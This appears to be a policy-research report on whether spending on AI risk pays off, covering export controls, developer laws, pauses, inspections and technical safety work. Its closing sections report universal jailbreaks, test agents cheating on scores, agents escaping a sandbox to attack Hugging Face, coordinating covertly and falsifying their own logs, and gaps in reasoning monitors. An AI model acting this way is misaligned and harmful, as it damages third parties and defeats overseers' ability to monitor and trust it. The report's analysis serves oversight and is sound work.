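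The result is more sensitive to the dollar value placed on a life than this range suggests. Health services often value a year of life in good health rather than a whole life. At $100,000 per healthy year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit of a 0.1-point reduction at about $412 billion, barely above the cost. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends valuing such a year at £20,000 to £30,000 when judging treatments. At those values, the measures would fail the cost-benefit test unless they reduced the risk by considerably more than 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley reply that such thresholds are out of date and have no particular moral basis.

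The calculation also leaves out the benefits of preventing smaller disasters and protecting people in other countries. On its cautious figures, a $1 trillion project that reduced the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

For a funder interested in AI, the main difficulty is that most of the $400 billion isn't for AI. The itemised costs add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for protection against biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety and governance get "up to $10 billion", or about 3% of the itemised costs, so the favourable ratio for the whole package could hold even if the AI part achieved nothing.

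### How little a programme has to achieve

Break-even analysis avoids part of this difficulty by calculating how effective a programme must be for its benefits to equal its cost, rather than guessing how effective it will be. The reader can then decide whether the programme could plausibly be that effective.

Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures give such a threshold for the AI money alone. If lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, a $10 billion programme pays for itself by lowering it by 0.0015 points, which is a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Ord's 10% for AI works out at about 1% a decade, so the programme would need to remove less than 1/600 of that risk. If Ord's figure is ten times too high, the programme would need to remove 1/65 of the risk, which still seems possible for a decade of well-run research.

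RAND, an American research organisation, applied the method in March 2026 to a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), RAND examined whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In an October 2025 report, RAND had asked what must be true for different kinds of prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their cost.

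A break-even calculation doesn't have to assume a catastrophe. Jackson argues that some AI accidents are inevitable in complex, closely connected systems, and that many moderate accidents can add up to a very large cost. He cites AI agents that have leaked confidential information and erased companies' code. He also cites an earlier study he wrote with David Frelinger, which describes possible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

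Suppose a programme costs $10 billion over ten years and AI accidents cost the country $50 billion a year. The programme breaks even if it prevents 2% of the damage over that period. If accidents cost only $5 billion a year, it has to prevent 20%. Both damage figures are invented for illustration, but officials could replace them with real ones as insurers and companies record their losses.

Leaving out catastrophe therefore makes the estimate easier to check. It also lets a programme pass the test by making everyday products more reliable while doing nothing about the risks that most worry Shulman and Thornley. If Jackson is right that some accidents are inevitable, research can prevent only part of the damage, so some of the money should go to coping with the rest.

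### Weak points in the estimates

No global catastrophe of the kind Shulman and Thornley describe has happened, so estimates of its probability rely on judgement. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. This difference suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in phrasing. They also cite a survey question that combined extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment" as a single outcome, whereas the value of a statistical life covers only death.

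Governments can partly avoid this problem for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley point out that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and that Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, and governments can estimate this without forecasting an unprecedented event. There is no comparable record for AI, and nobody can be sure they have listed all the ways it could go badly wrong.

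With a break-even threshold as low as 1 in 65,000, a funder can be very unsure about the risk and still have good reason to spend the first few billion. As spending grows, the threshold rises and the quality of the risk estimate matters more.

It is harder to defend the claims about how much risk the money would reduce. Jones assumes a smooth curve relating spending to risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and accept that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar and concede that a full defence would need more space.

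Spending $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 points on Jones's baseline curve, whereas Shulman and Thornley assume it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much. Their figure also covers pandemics and nuclear war, which may explain some of the gap, but a disagreement of that size shows how little evidence supports either figure. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, also describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain. They therefore surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising measures, so their results rank opinions and do not measure effects.

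Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their package saves American lives at about $2.2 million each, which is cheap by the standards of American regulation. Counting lives saved worldwide lowers the cost to about $80,000 a life. But a foundation that can save a life in a poor country for around $5,000 has a much cheaper alternative, unless it thinks the package is far more effective than these figures imply or it gives great weight to future generations.

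Even a correct total doesn't show that existing programmes could use the money. One per cent of American GDP is about 31,000 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. At the $450,000 a person that IFP's estimate for CAISI implies, it would pay for roughly 690,000 staff. Jones's curve leaves out such limits, because it assumes that money turns into safety at the same rate whether or not anyone has trained the researchers. A sudden increase might mostly raise the salaries of people who already do the work. The total supports expanding programmes and training more people, but the pace should depend on the marginal return, which is the risk reduction bought by the next dollar.

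### What counts as spending

"Spending" also has different meanings across the studies. In the Covid-19 comparison, Jones counts output that people gave up, so nobody had to receive money or hire anyone. In his model, spending is any income that people don't consume, and he doesn't specify what it buys. A rule that delayed a profitable AI system by a year could fit this definition, since its main cost would be lost output. But Jones assumes that AI will be developed, so he doesn't consider stopping it. The only policy he names is a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, which he raises as a closing question.

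Shulman and Thornley count government spending. Their AI budget covers alignment research, which is technical mitigation, and research on laws and institutions, which might lead to upstream prevention. It excludes what any resulting rules would cost companies or customers. RAND's March 2026 analysis covers research and development, so it compares a research programme with its cost, not with a licensing system.

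None of them separately estimates what a dollar achieves in upstream prevention and in technical mitigation, so they cannot show how to divide money between the two. To compare them, a funder needs to know the effect and full cost of each, including any sales that companies lose.

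## What does upstream prevention achieve for its cost?

Chip export controls are the only measure with a record of outcomes among those that could keep companies from building or releasing a dangerous AI system. They have held back China's chip industry a great deal and its AI models much less. For laws on frontier developers, the evidence so far shows at most that developers comply. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that a company can stop work when it wants to. No government has yet tried an AI agreement with inspections. These measures cost the public budget little, but they can cost companies and their customers far more.

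### How chip controls should lower risk

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a handful of companies supply them. A government that controls chip sales can therefore influence who can build the most capable systems. If fewer developers can build them, there are fewer chances that one will make a serious mistake or use a dangerous model for hostile purposes. A larger lead might also let the leading developers spend time on safety without being overtaken, though the chip rules don't require them to.

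The United States first pressed the Netherlands to block sales to China of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In October 2022 it also restricted sales of the chips themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the rules rely on performance thresholds, so a chip above the threshold needs a licence and a slower one may not. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slower versions for the Chinese market.

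The US government has since changed its chip export limits several times. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than those slower versions, to approved Chinese customers. The government was to take a 25% fee.

### What enforcement found in 2025 and 2026

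The House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

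Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The records list the approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

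*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The similar results support the estimate somewhat, but both methods rely largely on the same journalism and court papers, and Epoch's assumed detection rate for smuggled chips ranges from 10% to 80%.

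The publicly alleged cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of the cases Epoch lists by name:

| Case | What investigators or reporters allege | H100-equivalents counted by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, a US server maker | Staff diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | About 50,000 imported chips are missing from its data centres | About 111,000 |
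| Aperia | Diversion of $250 million of chips | About 10,000 |
| Li Ming | Diversion of $140 million of chips | About 5,600 |
| Hao Global ("Operation Gatekeeper") | A network smuggled at least $160 million of chips | 1,776 |

Neither of the two large cases is proven. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing what the company imported with what Nvidia counted at its sites. For Operation Gatekeeper, Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) gives the Justice Department's total of $160 million, while Epoch counts only the chips that the plea deal indicates reached China.

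Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents from all sources at the end of 2025. Perfect enforcement would have cut that by about a third. If every chip that Commerce licensed over the following six months had been delivered, the total would have risen by nearly half, since an H200 counts the same as an H100 under the performance measure in the American rules. The licenses therefore allowed more computing power than all the smuggling supplied, and a larger enforcement budget can't make up for a generous licensing policy.

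The Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in twelve months, more than its yearly budget (Fortune 2026). The largest was $252 million, which Applied Materials paid for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. But if investigators catch a quarter of shipments, which is Epoch's median guess for diverted chips, a fine of twice the value of the goods works out to an expected fine of half their value. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so smuggling may still be profitable for anyone not deterred by the risk of prison.

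Inspections have proved easy to fool. In the Supermicro case, the person meant to audit the front company in August 2025 was allegedly off site, enjoying entertainment the company had paid for, and was sent photographs of dummy servers with fake labels, according to TechRadar. The conspirators used dummies again at a second audit, after which the bureau put a hold on shipments. Chinese firms operating inside the United States can also buy advanced chips freely, so prosecutors have to prove an illegal export or a customs offence, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026).

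Some chip leaks matter more than others. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty-six chips may help a military laboratory, but they are too few to train a frontier model.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. This was generally legal until late 2026, and Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't include it.

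Technical evidence suggests that developers in China have obtained the use of such chips by some means. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue used this pattern to infer the type of chip from published weights. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that companies may not export to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched older chips.

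The method's results matched the developers' statements in all 24 cases where they had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. DePue also estimated that two of the models each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, and that some of the clusters cost roughly $200 million to $300 million. The fingerprint shows only which chip created the starting weights, so it supports but doesn't prove the claim that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. It also can't show where the chips were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* notes that the companies may not have broken any rule.

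On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on renting out computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give companies with Chinese parents access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. They also need one to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule came four years after the first chip controls and is too recent to have shown any effect.

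### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

Export controls have had their clearest effect on chipmaking. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), without the controls China's main chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first of ASML's most advanced machines in 2019 and probably bought many more, and it might by now be the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. With the controls in place, the US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory chips.

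Chinese models have suffered much less. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which runs to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The United States has therefore added about seven times as much computing power as China, while its models lead by about seven months. Companies can rent chips located in other countries, so these shares don't show exactly how much computing power each country's companies use. The comparison still suggests that a modest further cut in China's chip supply would delay its models by weeks or months.

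Not all of the Chinese laboratories' lag comes from export controls. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that they lack computing power because of both the controls and limited capital. Limited capital could explain much of the lag. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the controls, Chinese companies might still have bought fewer chips than their American rivals.

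DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on chip shipments were. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimated that computing costs Chinese companies around 60% more than it would without export controls. If that is right, the controls make AI development in China much more expensive, but a rich company or a determined state can still afford it.

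The controls may limit how widely Chinese companies can run a model more than they limit its quality. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. AI Frontiers treats this evidence cautiously because media reports suggest that up to 80% of China's AI chips may sit unused in badly run data centres. Scale of use matters for safety because an attacker who can run ten thousand copies of a hacking agent is more dangerous than one who can run ten.

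*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how Chinese developers adapted to the scarcity created by chip controls, partly by building on open models, a side effect that a safety funder should count against the controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

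### What the controls cost

The bureau's budget, $235 million in 2026 for all its work, is the smallest part of the cost of export restrictions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that the restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter. If that continued for a year, the loss would be $32 billion, about 136 times the bureau's budget. Lost sales overstate the cost to society, because Nvidia saves the expense of making the chips and can use some of that capacity to supply other customers. Companies also pay for lawyers and customer checks, and may permanently lose customers abroad.

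The break-even method shows how much this matters. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, Americans gain $646 billion if the chance of a global catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points. Ten years of the bureau's 2026 budget would therefore break even if it lowered that chance by about 1 in 275,000. If the $32 billion a year also counted in full, the controls would have to lower it by about 1 in 2,000. The smaller reduction is easy to believe, but the larger one is not, at least for a measure that delays one country's models by months.

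A government may still think that the controls' military purposes alone justify the price.

### Duties on frontier developers

Legal duties on developers should lower risk by requiring them to look for dangers before release and report incidents to the authorities, with penalties if they don't. The state needs officials who can read the filings and judge whether they are true.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty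 of $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois also have frontier laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

None of these laws requires a company to get a licence before training a model. Only the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is upstream prevention in the strict sense. The other duties affect release only if publicity, fear of lawsuits or the discovery of a problem leads the company to wait.

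Congress may replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, is now reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems.

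The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is the clearest upstream power in any of these proposals, and unlike a release rule, it covers internal use. The Secretary would need evidence that could survive a court challenge. CAISI's testers are the people most able to supply it, so this kind of prevention would depend on a budget that counts as technical mitigation.

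The public cost is modest. An office of 50 people to read filings, check audits and bring cases would cost about $24 million a year, at the roughly $470,000 a post in NIST's 2027 request. Measuring what the office achieves is harder. A regulator can count published frameworks, completed audits and reports that arrive on time, but these measure compliance. Incident reports are particularly hard to interpret because a good reporting law increases their number. To show an outcome, officials would need cases in which a duty led a company to find and fix a dangerous fault, or to postpone a release. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and a contested case against a large company usually takes much longer.

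### Pauses

A pause temporarily stops training, release or use so that a developer can fix a fault or defenders can prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, showing that a company in a commercial race can halt expensive work and survive, at least for a short time.

Pauses that companies chose themselves are weaker evidence about pauses that a government would order. Each company decided what to stop, when and for how long, and it could keep the parts of its business that earned the most. A company is most likely to pause when doing so serves its own interests, for instance because a faulty system threatens its reputation. A government order would matter most when the company wants to continue. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its categorical promise to pause, which Wallsten describes, suggests that a company will commit to less when rivals are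 close behind.

An American intervention in 2026 comes closer to a test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter in which the government required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

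A government can take a frontier model off the market with a letter, under existing export law and at almost no cost to its own budget. But the order restricted who could use the models, and it cut off everyone, including Americans, only by accident. A requirement about transfers to foreigners doesn't by itself stop a company from training a stronger model. Nobody has shown that the interruption prevented any harm.

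Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, introducing a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill would bind only developers under U.S. jurisdiction, and the government would need access to their computing records to check that they had stopped. No regulator got that access under the voluntary pauses.

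### An agreement with inspections

An international agreement could hold rival countries to the same limit on training, with inspectors to check that each complies, so that no country loses out by complying.

An AI inspectorate is usually compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's regular budget for this work was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s and covered more than 180 countries. That is less than the United States spends on the Bureau of Industry and Security, but at least fifteen times CAISI's appropriation. If an AI inspectorate cost the same, a group of rich countries could fund it without serious difficulty.

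The comparison is useful for judging scale, but it understates the difficulty. Uranium and plutonium have few uses, give off radiation and take large plants to produce. AI chips do ordinary work in ordinary data centres, and an inspector who finds 10,000 of them still has to determine whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that export controls already assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, spot its diversion through third countries and detect rented or pooled computing. The controls provide none of these abilities. An agreement would need all of them, plus a way to check the size of a training run without exposing the company's secrets. Dummy servers, like those in the Supermicro case, can also deceive inspectors on a simple visit.

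AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors could begin with a few companies. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify the location of its chips, but location verification is a small part of the equipment inspectors would need, and Nvidia designed it for export compliance.

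Nuclear inspections also show that an agreement can warn of a weapons programme without giving inspectors the power to stop it. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a weapon in 2006. For AI the warning might be much shorter, because a country that already owns the chips can start a large training run without building anything.

A funder should also separate the cost of inspections from the cost of limiting training. Inspectors might cost a few hundred million dollars a year, while a binding limit would mean losing the income and discoveries that larger models would have produced. That loss could be thousands of times the cost of inspections, but nobody knows its size.

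### Objections and replies

Rules tend to lag behind the technology. Nvidia designed chips to fit under the thresholds, and the rental rule came after Chinese companies were already routinely renting chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers now improve models through better algorithms and design as well as computing power, so limits on chips become less effective each year. Supporters can reply that a developer with more chips can use the same efficient methods and stay ahead. An agency with broad legal authority can also update its thresholds without waiting for a new law, as Commerce did in November, but updating the rules does little about published weights because no later rule can recall them.

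Strict rules in one country may push the activity elsewhere, as with rented data centres in Malaysia and Thailand, and a developer could also move its training. A country can limit this by attaching the rule to something the developer can't easily leave behind. The European duties apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it trains, and American chip rules still apply once a chip is abroad. The European approach depends on a large market and the American one on a near-monopoly on supply, so a small country acting alone has much less power.

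*Mutually Assured Deregulation* offers another argument against the fear of losing an AI race. It argues that a lead in AI probably won't last long before competitors reach similar capabilities, so a country gives up little by regulating. The argument is persuasive, but it also weakens the case for chip controls, because if rivals will catch up quickly anyway, the controls do little to delay them. Anyone who uses the argument to defend licensing should expect less from export controls.

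Preventive measures also deprive people of the benefits of the systems they block. Every user of Mythos and Fable lost access because of a rule about foreigners. A regulator's budget doesn't show how large such losses are across the economy, or how much of them is recovered later when a system is only delayed. Better-designed measures can reduce the losses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found no harm to innovation from chip controls across thirty firms. The study covered firms under the controls of the time, so it can't settle what stricter ones would do.

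The most serious objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure. Epoch's comparison of Chinese and American models starts in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it has no earlier gap for comparison. The controls may have had no effect, with Chinese models seven months behind only because Chinese firms had less money, or they may have stopped Chinese models from drawing level or pulling ahead.

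Partial comparisons are possible, though. AI Frontiers notes that China has greatly expanded its production of less advanced chips, for which it could buy the machines freely, but remains a marginal producer of AI chips, for which it couldn't. AI chips are harder to make, but both industries have the same government, workforce and subsidies, so the contrast is good evidence that the equipment controls worked. No similar comparison exists yet for developers' duties. One may become possible if American states keep different rules for several years and companies behave differently in each, but a frontier company usually releases the same model everywhere.

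Even for chips, the evidence shows only that China has fewer of them and, less certainly, that its models arrive somewhat later. A safety funder wants to know whether fewer people will come to harm, which depends on what the American companies did with their lead and on whether a Chinese model that arrived seven months later was any safer.

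## What do technical safety work and resilience spending achieve for their cost?

Technical safety work is easier to measure than export controls, because researchers can compare the same model before and after a fix. Results from 2025 and 2026 show that government testers find serious weaknesses, and that cheap methods can reduce faults that researchers already know how to measure. But OpenAI left its best monitoring off during tests that ended in a break-in at another company, and its newest model is harder to monitor that way. The victim's own defences, a form of resilience, worked better. Most of the other evidence for resilience spending comes from attacks and outbreaks unrelated to AI.

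### What government testers found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests. Some of them measure how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. AISI's testers found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tried, but finding jailbreaks is taking longer. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations.

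Protection that takes several hours to break may stop an amateur, but an attacker who can hire an expert at $150 an hour would pay only $1,500 for ten hours of work. Protection also varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so an attacker can look for the company that is easiest to attack.

It is unclear how much of the improvement AISI caused. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits AISI's work with strengthening safeguards in real systems, but developers had their own reasons to strengthen them. A fair test would compare models that AISI examined before release with similar models that it did not.

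Other tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. AISI has 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank models, but they show that a complete attack is possible.

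Testing also creates some risk. On 28 July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. In October AISI described changes to its security and said that work remained. A testing budget therefore has to cover containment as well as testers.

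### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Research grants take longer to show results. AISI's Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund held about £27 million, some of it from companies, so the awards averaged at most £450,000 each. Ten months later, it is too early to judge the projects.

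*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) cites an older American programme of small, fast grants for exploratory research, in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative" results. If that rate is a rough guide, about six of the Alignment Project's projects would do the same, though the count depends heavily on who decides what is transformative.

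*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested a much cheaper way to do some of this research. It covered ten faults that already have public tests, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five AI agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. They could read one another's results, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

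Chen and colleagues scored each method by what share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined three to five tests per fault so that a method scored zero if any one of them showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

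For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

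The test favoured the agents. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents also did not remove the faults. In a side experiment on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

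Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the corrected version scored 65% on an audit of ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That is a striking result for so little data, but it covers only those ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

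Thirty runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 that began without one. If the finding holds up, ideas for fixing known faults are no longer scarce, but there is a shortage of good tests for unmeasured faults. Public funders may then achieve more by paying people to build such tests.

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the method may not extend much further. Many tasks in alignment research depend on judgement and have no test for whether the answer is right. People and AI agents can overlook the same mistakes in these tasks, which may produce a body of research that looks convincing but is wrong. A developer would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe, which is worse than knowing that the problem remains unsolved.

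### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to.

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by running them in isolated virtual computers, with some safeguards turned off so that the test would show their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in a shared internal service, used it to exchange messages and eventually reached the internet. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating in the main model involved.

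Staff had several chances to notice, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
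| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that the shared service had been compromised | OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and link its agents to the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its role on 21 July |

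Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as describing a failure to act on several warnings. Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

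OpenAI concluded that both the models' behaviour and its own precautions had failed. It had monitors that read what its models write as they reason, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and controls in the version its customers use could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

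Both estimates come from OpenAI, which had by then used what it learned from this attack to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert might not have been enough either, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Paying for better monitors in 2025 would probably not have prevented any of the attack. OpenAI had no rule about where to run its existing monitors, and nobody had clear authority to stop a test. It now requires monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

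Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The difference matters for the fix, because a model trained not to look up answers might still tamper with the scorer. In about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the log of their own actions, which an inspector would rely on as evidence.

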